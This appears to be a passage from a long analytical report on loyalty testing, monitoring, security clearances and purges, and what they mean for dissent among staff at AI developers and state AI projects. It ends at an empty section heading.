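The Regents, the university's governing board, adopted the oath in March 1949 at the suggestion of the university's president, Robert Sproul. Employees had to swear that they did not support any organization that advocated overthrowing the government. The university had refused to employ communists since 1940, arguing that party members could not be objective, and most professors accepted that policy. Sproul apparently hoped that the oath would keep the state legislature from taking control of loyalty matters at the university,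 according to Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*.

Ernst Kantorowicz, a medieval historian, warned at a faculty meeting that June that oaths tend to acquire new clauses. Within days the Regents changed the text to name the Communist Party. In February 1950 they voted to dismiss anyone who did not sign. Two months later they moved the statement from the oath into the employment contract and let those who refused to sign explain themselves to faculty committees. The committees cleared 61 of them, some of whom then signed. In August the Regents voted 12 to 10 to overrule the committees and dismiss the 31 who still had not signed.

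The oath failed as a way of finding communists. No evidence emerged that any of the 31 was a communist, and a Regent who voted for the dismissals said the board had never accused a professor of being one. Kantorowicz, one of those dismissed, had belonged to an anti-socialist militia in Germany and had lost his post at Frankfurt after refusing to take the Nazi oath. A communist who wanted to stay hidden could have signed. The Regents do not seem to have trusted signatures much either. The Harvard Crimson's *Fight on California Oath Continues* pointed out that they dismissed Irving Fox, a Berkeley teaching assistant who had signed.

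The oath worked better as a test of obedience. By July 1950 another Regent, Cornelius Haggerty, was complaining that the dispute was no longer about communism but about "demanding obedience to the law of the Regents". Refusing an oath carries a risk, so it is a small sample of the resistance that a worried leadership wants to predict. The 31 had shown that they would disobey an instruction they thought was wrong even if they would lose their jobs for it. The Regents learned much less about the people who signed.

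The professors won in court, but on narrow grounds. In *Tolman v. Underhill* (1952), the California Supreme Court held that the Regents could not add their own oath because state law already prescribed one for all state employees. The court did not rule on the claim that the Regents' oath violated civil rights. According to *Calif Courts Junk Teacher Loyalty Oath* (1952), the professors could have their jobs back only if they signed a newer state oath under the Levering Act. That oath was also directed against communists, and the UC Irvine account calls it even more onerous than the one they had refused.

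### The word of a friend

In hiring by personal recommendation, a trusted employee vouches for a friend or former colleague, and the leader hires that person, often without advertising the post. Candidates can't easily prepare for this test because the evidence comes from years of ordinary contact, including things they said in private. The employee also risks their own reputation by vouching for someone.

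When staff are hired on recommendation, the errors come mostly from the recommender. People vouch for those they like or owe a favor, and the supply of trusted people soon runs out, as Saddam Hussein's did. A recruit may also be loyal to the recommender rather than the leader. If a research manager recruits half of a team and then falls out with the chief executive, the team may well leave with the manager.

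### Polygraphs and the base-rate problem

A polygraph records bodily signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner uses these signs to judge whether the person is being deceptive. An agency may then investigate further, refuse to hire the person or deny them access to secrets. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers in the United States from using the test, so the test matters mainly for government projects.

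The standard assessment of the polygraph is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The council plotted 52 sets of laboratory data against curves with values of 0.81 and 0.91, and concluded that the polygraph beats chance on people who have not learned to defeat it. Screening is probably harder than a laboratory test or a criminal investigation, because in those the examiner can ask about one known event.

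Even a good test runs into trouble when what it looks for is rare. The council's example has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The examiners set the threshold so that the test catches 8 of the 10. At an accuracy of about 0.9, roughly 16% of the innocent employees fail too. There are 9,990 of them, so the test flags about 1,600 innocent people. The chance that a flagged employee is a spy is then

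8 / (8 + 1,600) ≈ 0.5%

The examiners could move the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people failed, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The report's *Appendix I* makes the more general point that if no more than 1 person in 1,000 is a serious risk, then for each spy the test catches, at least hundreds of innocent people get the same result.

The National Research Council mentions evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph test as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. An employee whom managers already suspect of disloyalty might therefore fail partly because of that suspicion.

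The polygraph may still be useful for security, because fear of the test could deter some spies or make people confess. False alarms do less harm when an agency treats a failed test only as a reason to look more closely.

### Why dissent is different from spying

People who would refuse an order are much more common than spies, so testing for them gives different results. Suppose that 20% of the 10,000 employees would refuse a particular order, and that the leadership had a test for this as accurate as the polygraph in the council's example. The last column of the table shows a weaker test, perhaps closer to an essay question, which catches half of those who would refuse and wrongly flags 30% of the others.

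| | Spies, council's example | Refusal, equally accurate test | Refusal, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would do it | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,400 |
| Share of flagged employees who would do it | 0.5% | 56% | 29% |
| Share of unflagged employees who would do it | 0.02% | 5.6% | 15% |

With the more accurate test, more than half of the flagged employees would refuse. But the test flags 29% of the workforce, far too many for most organizations to fire. The test is easier to use in hiring, because leaders with plenty of applicants lose less by turning good people away. Even so, 5.6% of the people who pass would still refuse, nearly three times the 2% assumed for the loyal candidate in the worked example.

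That may be enough to prevent collective resistance, however. If most employees would join in once a tenth of their colleagues were resisting, an initial 20% would spread the refusal to nearly everyone, but 5.6% would be too few to start it spreading. A leader can therefore misjudge many individuals and still change what the group does. The weaker test would not prevent the spread in this example, because it leaves 15%.

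These figures overstate how well the tests would work, because they rest on the assumption that an employee who will refuse already intends to. A spy has something to hide when the examiner asks about it, but an employee who will one day refuse an order may not know it yet, because the refusal depends on the order. Someone who is happy to work on a military contract might refuse to hide a failed safety test from the board. People also change their minds during a crisis. Ilya Sutskever helped fire Sam Altman and then supported his return within days, so a test of his loyalty at either point would have been misleading about the other.

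A leader could get a better prediction by describing the planned order in the test, but that would reveal the plan to the people most likely to leak it.

### Monitoring what staff write

Monitoring covers what people write at work, when they are not trying to pass a test. The employer collects emails, chat messages and documents, a person or program searches them for certain words, contacts or attitudes, and a manager receives a list of names. Companies have ordinary security reasons to keep these records, such as detecting when an employee copies confidential files, but managers can also search them for critics.

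In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described what may have been a search of this kind by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees had warned managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk in staff communications, including Microsoft Teams messages. A third source had heard something similar.

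Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used such software. The EPA said it was looking at AI to become more efficient but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly address whether AI was monitoring its staff, and the White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, opened an investigation into these reports and similar ones about the Department of Veterans Affairs. The search remains an allegation, but the warning may still have had an effect. One manager reportedly told staff to be careful what they said, typed and did, and people who believe they are being watched have reason to keep quiet even if no software is running.

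AI mainly makes monitoring cheaper. If 1,000 employees each send 50 messages a day, a security team can't read all 50,000, but a language model can. If the model wrongly flags one message in 1,000 as disloyal, it produces 50 false alerts a day, or an average of 12.5 per employee over 250 working days. Almost everybody would be flagged at some point, so the leadership would have to look for people with unusually many alerts. At an AI company, those might well be the safety researchers, whose job is to write about what could be wrong with its models.

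Monitoring also misses more as people adapt to it. Employees who know about it can complain on private phones or in person instead. Another of Reuters' sources said DOGE's own staff were communicating on Signal, an app that can make messages disappear after a set time.

### Hiding and staying away

A test changes people's behavior once they know about it. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), which popularized the term preference falsification. People value saying what they think, but they also care about the consequences. A heavier penalty for dissent therefore produces more public agreement without changing anyone's mind. The California professors who signed the oath just before the deadline probably still disliked it.

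This helps a leader at first, because employees who see only loyal colleagues are less likely to reach their thresholds. But the leader also sees only apparent loyalty and can't tell how many people are pretending. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the rulers. Once some people protested, others learned how many agreed with them. A workforce that has learned to pass loyalty tests could likewise seem calm for years and then turn on its leadership within days.

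Other people select themselves out by avoiding the test. A faculty report from February 1951, cited in *The loyalty oath* (McKay, 1998), counted 37 people who had resigned from the University of California in protest and 47 who had refused job offers there. It counted 26 who had been forced out, slightly fewer than the 31 in the UC Irvine account. On these figures, the university lost many more people through their own decisions than through dismissal. It also had to drop 55 courses.

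The people who turned the university down were not particularly radical. They included the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Like the others, he could refuse because he had a good position elsewhere. An AI developer that introduced an oath would probably also lose the researchers with the best outside options first.

The federal essay question could have discouraged opponents of the president from applying even if managers misread the essays or never looked at them, and supporters may have found the jobs more attractive. The unions' lawyers argue that the question chilled applicants' speech, but nobody seems to have measured how many people it put off. If the effect was large, the question changed who joined the civil service, even though managers learned almost nothing about individual candidates from the essays.

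Leaders can also find willing people without asking about their opinions. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel, 2020) studied the careers of 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, mostly under military dictatorship. Officers who had performed poorly were more likely to join the secret police. They were stuck in the regular hierarchy and at risk of discharge, and secret police work, though burdensome, offered them a way to save their careers. Career records cannot show motives directly, and commanders may have steered some weak officers into the job. Still, the pattern fits Zakharov's argument that people with poor outside options work harder for their current leader.

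As a sign of loyalty, a stalled career has an advantage over a professed opinion, because it is easy to observe and few people would fake one. AI companies probably have few people with stalled careers among their leading researchers, who can soon find work elsewhere. They may have more among employees whose visas tie them to the company, and a state project with no rival employer could have many. Even those who were not brilliant researchers could be useful to leaders who wanted someone to read other employees' messages.

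## Security clearances and the power to withdraw them

A government that runs secret work can withdraw the security clearance of an employee it distrusts without having to find out what they think. The employee can then no longer lawfully do their job. AI companies have nothing quite like this, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give them, or a state AI project, much of the same power.

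### How a clearance works

In the United States, a person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency or contractor sponsors them for a particular job. Clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records and, for the highest level, interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies add a polygraph test, although it produces false alarms. The standard check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

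An adjudicator then compares the file with Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has applied across the government since 2017. It contains 13 guidelines, on allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that count against a person and facts that can outweigh them. Large debts, for example, count less against an applicant if they came from a divorce and the applicant is paying them off. An adjudicator who is still in doubt must decide against the applicant.

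Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five or ten years, depending on the level. Continuous vetting has largely replaced this. Automated systems continually check criminal, financial and other records and alert officials when they find a possible problem.

An agency that sees a problem can suspend a person's access at once and investigate afterwards. Before the agency revokes the clearance permanently, a 1995 executive order entitles the employee to a written explanation, the documents behind it, a chance to reply with a lawyer's help, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. The agency has to explain only as much as national security allows, and its head appoints the panel. The head can also refuse any of these steps by certifying that the step would reveal classified information.

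Employees of private contractors generally get a hearing before an administrative judge because of a case William Greene won in the Supreme Court in 1959. Greene, an aeronautical engineer, had lost his clearance and his career partly on the word of informants he never got to question.

### What courts will review

The leading case on security clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, a clearance because of past criminal convictions, then removed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The full board decided it had no power to examine the Navy's reasons, but a federal appeals court ruled that it did. The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court. It held that the board could check whether the job required a clearance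 and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide for itself whether Egan was a security risk.

*Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a Stanford Law Review symposium, argues that people often misunderstand this opinion. The Court was deciding what a statute allowed one board to do. That same year, in *Webster v. Doe*, it let a gay man whom the CIA had fired bring constitutional claims.

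Lower courts have often read *Egan* more broadly. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him because his job required one. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, the federal appeals court for Washington, DC held, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, that *Egan* stops courts from reviewing such claims, including those that rest on the Constitution. In April 2026 another appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for an earlier discrimination complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the court described *Egan* as a "nonjurisdictional limit". Courts may therefore take such cases but still can't second-guess the clearance decision.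 A federal statute forbids agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but complaints under it go to inspectors general, and it gives employees no right to sue over the merits of a decision.

Courts have more scope to review an ordinary dismissal than the withdrawal of a clearance. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their firing over work on diversity programs, as Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported. The government then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. The officers would probably have had a weaker case if the agencies had withdrawn their clearances instead.

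### Why withdrawal is such a strong tool

An official needs only a doubt about an employee to suspend their security clearance, whereas a manager who fires someone for misconduct has to say what the person did. The suspended employee is out of the building the same day and can no longer resist by withholding work. They may never learn the details.

Losing a clearance also hurts a person's job prospects more than most dismissals do. A researcher fired by a company can join a rival within weeks, but a revocation stays in government records, where the next agency or contractor will see it. The person may never do secret work again. By Zakharov's logic, cleared employees who have watched a colleague lose a clearance may work harder to keep their leader in place.

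Withdrawing a few clearances can prevent a larger refusal. Suppose a project has 300 researchers, of whom 36 would refuse a certain order on their own, and most of the others would join once a tenth of their colleagues had refused. The 36 make up 12% of the staff, so the refusal spreads. If the leadership suspends the clearances of ten of them beforehand, 26 of the remaining 290 would still refuse, but that is only 9%, so the refusal stays small. The leadership has to identify ten of the 36 in advance. This is hard to do with questionnaires or polygraphs, but the people most likely to refuse first have often already complained, which makes them easier to find.

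Withdrawing clearances from many people delays the leadership's own work, because every replacement needs a clearance too. A project that suspended a hundred researchers could wait months for new ones.

Most withdrawals follow from problems unrelated to dissent, such as debts, drug use or false answers on the questionnaire. This is partly why withdrawal is so useful to a leader who wants to remove a critic, since one more suspension doesn't look unusual.

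### The loyalty programs of Truman and Eisenhower

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on the whole civil service. Republicans had just won Congress after accusing his administration of tolerating communists, and Soviet agents had in fact worked in the government during the war. Under Truman's order, a board could dismiss an employee if it had reasonable grounds to think the person disloyal. Membership in an organization on the attorney general's list, or "sympathetic association" with one, counted as evidence.

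Employees could have a hearing and an appeal, but usually could not find out who had accused them. Dorothy Bailey, who worked at the US Employment Service, lost her job over statements from informants whose names even the board members did not know. The Supreme Court split evenly on her case in 1951, which left the dismissal in place. That year Truman made dismissal easier by requiring only a reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty.

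President Eisenhower replaced the program in April 1953. Under his order, agencies had to ask whether employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Besides political loyalty, this test covered heavy drinking, drug addiction and "sexual perversion", by which officials meant homosexuality. Officials argued that foreign spies could blackmail gay employees. A Senate committee had looked for examples in 1950 and could cite only one, an Austrian officer from before the First World War. The argument was also circular, since much of a blackmailer's power came from the threat that the government would fire the victim. Historians' estimates of the number of gay and lesbian employees who lost their jobs in these years run from 5,000 to tens of thousands.

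The two programs together screened about five million people between 1947 and 1956. By a common estimate, agencies dismissed around 2,700 of them and another 12,000 resigned. The figures don't show how many resigned because they had something to hide and how many because they could not face a hearing. The program did little to catch spies in its early years. The chairman of Truman's Loyalty Review Board told senators in 1950 that it had not found a single case of espionage.

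### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

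In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while the government investigated. Most of the charges that followed concerned communists he had known, including his wife, his brother and a former girlfriend. The most damaging charge concerned an approach in 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he reported the approach only months later and then lied to security officers about it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it.

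Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing, which ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before a board of three. He formally had the protections that clearance holders have today, but the board spent a week with his FBI file before the hearing began, while his own lawyer had no clearance and could not see the secret parts. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's phones and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an old opponent of his.

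All three board members found that Oppenheimer was loyal, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about using him again. The commission then voted four to one against him on June 29. Its majority did not cite his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and relied instead on his associations and "fundamental defects in his character".

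There was a case against J. Robert Oppenheimer even apart from his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of a foreign power, which would also worry an adjudicator today. But the Atomic Energy Commission had known nearly all of this in 1947, when it reviewed his file and cleared him. The main thing that changed between 1947 and 1953 was his advice. His consulting contract was due to expire on June 30, 1954, one day after the commission voted against him, so the commission could have ended his role by waiting. The formal finding went further because it was public and kept other agencies from consulting him.

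Oppenheimer's colleagues reacted angrily, but their anger did the government little harm at the time. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but there was no mass resignation. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. It is impossible to count how many advisers kept unwelcome opinions to themselves afterwards, but they had just seen the most famous scientist among them lose his clearance.

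In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm annulled the commission's decision on his clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people. They included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, the former Republican congresswoman Elizabeth Cheney and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The order gave no reason beyond the claim that their access was no longer in the national interest. Few people on the list still needed a clearance for their work, but Mark Zaid did, because he is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and other clients in national security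 cases.

Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali calling the revocation "retribution" for Zaid's representation of people who had complained about the government. Ali's opinion, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), opens with the rule that officials may not use their power to punish speech. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the government obeyed but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

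On appeal, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reported. The argument is a serious one, because judges see few secrets and would not bear the blame if they restored access to a spy. But at the hearing on May 14, 2026, the government's lawyer took it very far, saying courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, including race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Five civil liberties groups supported Zaid in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

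The court heard a related dispute on the same day. Trump had issued orders against four law firms (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey) that, among other things, suspended their lawyers' clearances. Four judges ruled against the orders in May and June 2025, and the Justice Department (2026) appealed. Paul Clement, for the firms, said the president had skipped the 13-step assessment that normally comes before a clearance decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The Texas Lawbook reported that he pointed to a Perkins Coie lawyer who had received a clearance after an individual assessment in February 2025, the month before the order against the firm. Clement also argued that the *Lee* decision does not help the government, because it concerned one person, not the entire staff of several firms.

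Zaid won his case in the trial court but went without a clearance for about nine months. Leaders who need to sideline a critic for only one decision or product release can do so even if they later lose the lawsuit.

### Why AI companies might need vetting

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Ideas are even easier to steal. Researchers told Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US State Department, that a single insight can make training ten times as efficient and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. In Gladstone's report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude from such interviews that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. Most of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this. The general worry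 is easier to accept, because securing the servers doesn't protect the ideas employees carry in their heads, so security also depends on who is employed.

A case at OpenAI made the insider threat more concrete. On or around September 30, 2026, the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and OpenAI fired him. The criminal complaint says cameras had recorded him about six times near the room, which he was not authorized to use, and that a new camera later recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had wrongly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according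 to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). A judge kept him in custody as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), and said a Saudi military official had booked his wife's flight out of the country. His lawyers replied that the family had planned to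 spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) give both accounts in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*.

A check at hiring might not have prevented what Alfozan is accused of, even if the charge is true. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley and was about to become a citizen. He had been a permanent resident since 2020, and American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban on foreign staff under those rules would have missed him too. A search of the room, camera footage and a record of who was allowed in proved more useful. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who drew a similar conclusion and called for tighter controls on employees'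 access to sensitive information.

### Washington's role in vetting AI staff

In June 2026 the US government made two moves that affected AI companies' staff. The milder one was in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help, but it does not give criteria for the vetting or specify what happens to an employee who fails.

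About a week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the episode and warns that the government could do the same with future models from any company. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models.

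Nobody seems to have aimed the letter at dissent, but it deprived a large group of employees of their work overnight, without any finding about any of them, at a private company where no one needed a clearance. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures cited by Just Security. Leaders who could grant exceptions to such a ban would have a strong hold over the people they exempted.

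Just Security's own proposal would match the checks to what a person can access. Companies that handle controlled technology already use technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see what. Most employees at AI companies would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, would face questions about travel, contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would need something close to a security clearance, with criteria adapted from SEAD 4, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

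This sensibly matches the burden to the risk and would leave most staff alone. But the people who test models for dangerous abilities are also the most likely to discover that a model is unsafe, so the employees with the most to report would be among those whose access was easiest to question.

California law is an obstacle to such vetting. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a counterintelligence specialist, told senators that companies can't run proper checks for foreign influence on those terms, because a candidate should not see such an assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources, but it would also bring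 the least accountable part of the clearance system into private employment, because a manager could act on a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, and the employee would have no stated reasons to rebut.

### Plans for a cleared state project

Some writers expect the government to take over frontier AI development, or think that it should. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location by about 2027 or 2028. He expected "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", and accepted them as necessary to keep superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) away from China.

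Aschenbrenner prefers a state project partly because he trusts old institutions more than chief executives. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government power, but his security measures would make it much harder for researchers to refuse. Researchers who can't easily resign have lost the safest form of protest, and under constant monitoring they can't quietly find out whether colleagues agree. He does propose that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would check the leadership but wouldn't help an employee who objects to an order.

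Gladstone's plan is more detailed. Harris and Harris want investigators to ask about family locations and travel. They also want continuous monitoring of employees' communications, with staff handing over personal phones and laptops for review. They consider the present clearance process too slow and too narrow, and would add data from advertising networks and the dark web. Foreign researchers could come in through a larger version of Limited Access Authorization, which already lets non-citizens see some secrets. An executive order would let the companies dismiss people based on the background checks, to avoid lawsuits for wrongful termination.

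Harris and Harris acknowledge that the measures would slow research, frustrate researchers and exclude some of the best ones. They say less about the effect on complaints, which is odd because much of their evidence came from employees who believed their companies were ignoring security problems and who talked to outsiders about it. One former researcher told them that companies were already trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. If the employees who spoke to outsiders had had to hand over their phones, Gladstone might not have been able to write its report.

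A project could be secure without clearing everyone. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at a developer does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules need apply only to small groups. The policy researcher Dean Ball warned in the same article that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the US National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions. Such a rule can stop a spy whom no one has identified, and it can also stop a leader if the leader doesn't choose both people.

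### Telling security vetting from ideological vetting

Vetting for security differs from vetting for opinions in four ways: the criteria are public, they concern conduct rather than beliefs, someone independent makes the decision, and the employee receives reasons for the decision and can appeal it. The table applies these four features to the main cases.

| | Public criteria | Conduct, not opinion | Independent decision | Reasons and appeal |
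|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clearance today | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since the agency head appoints the appeal panel | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| Truman's loyalty boards | Yes | No, memberships and sympathies counted | Partly | Yes, but often with anonymous accusers |
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Yes | Mixed | No | Yes |
| Zaid, 2025 | Not applied | No, according to Judge Ali | No | One general reason, then a lawsuit |
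| Just Security's proposal | Yes, adapted from SEAD 4 | Mostly | Company decides, perhaps on government advice | Reasons might stay secret |
| Gladstone's proposal | Not set out | Partly | Not set out | An order would block lawsuits |

Some security risks don't fit the table's division between conduct and opinion. Having a mother in Shanghai is neither, but it matters for security because a government can threaten her. One export rule handles such ties reasonably well. Under it, nationality alone does not rule out access, and companies can instead consider whether a person regularly travels to certain countries, does business there or stays in touch with their officials.

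Leaking is a form of staff resistance, but it also breaches the SEAD 4 guideline on protected information, so any security office will try to prevent it, whatever the leaker's motives. SEAD 4 has no guideline against criticizing a project, refusing an order as unlawful or resigning in protest. If an AI project began to treat those as warning signs, its vetting would have become loyalty screening, even if it were still called security vetting.

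Independence is probably the hardest of the four features to get. Oppenheimer had public criteria, written charges, a hearing and reasons, but they helped him little because the chairman of the body that judged him wanted him removed. The natural judge of a researcher's access at a company is a security chief who reports to the chief executive, and in a state project it would be an agency that wants the system finished.

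## Removing and reshuffling staff: timing, targets and scale

A person with no following usually goes quietly after losing a clearance or a job, but someone with many supporters may strike back before the dismissal takes effect. A leader who wants to remove powerful people therefore has to choose the moment carefully. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over the government.

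### Acting while rivals are weak

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that leaders purge when their rivals are temporarily unable to act, rather than when the leaders are in most danger. Strong rivals would answer a purge with a coup, as Musharraf's supporters did. If rivals are weak but expect to recover, they will put up with some losses and wait.

Sudduth's model has two periods. A coup would succeed with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. The dictator can weaken the elite by an amount c, which takes time to work and lowers the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). The elite compares the two chances and waits as long as the later one is at least as good, so the largest purge it will tolerate is

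c = p₂ / p₁ − 1

Suppose that a coup would have a 20% chance of succeeding now and a 50% chance next year. The dictator can purge up to c = 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 0.5 / 2.5 = 20% and makes the rivals' temporary weakness permanent. If the chances were 50% now and 20% next year, even the smallest purge would be a mistake, because the elite would already have every reason to strike before its chances fall.

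Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A removal counted as a purge if the officer was a popular rival, a critic of the leader's policies or a suspected plotter. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

Sudduth also needed a time when rivals were weak for some reason other than a purge, and chose the period just after a successful coup. The coup has shown everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler, so few people will join a plot against him for a while. In the data, leaders who took power in a coup were less likely than other leaders to be overthrown in a coup for about their first three years, and more likely to purge for about their first six. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at the start, when they were most vulnerable.

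New rulers may be taking revenge, which would produce the same pattern. Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the coup, and the result held after also leaving out those close to the previous government. A second test compared each leader's estimated risk of a coup with the usual level in that country. Purges were more common and reached higher ranks when the risk was below that level. This test is less direct than the first because the risk estimates come from a statistical model.

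Employees' power to resist also rises and falls. OpenAI's researchers were in an unusually strong position in November 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They would have been much weaker in a year when no competitor was hiring, or just after finishing a model that the company could sell without them. By Sudduth's logic, a leadership that wanted to remove critics would wait until employees were weak. Outsiders who watch only during a crisis could miss the removals.

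### After a failed challenge

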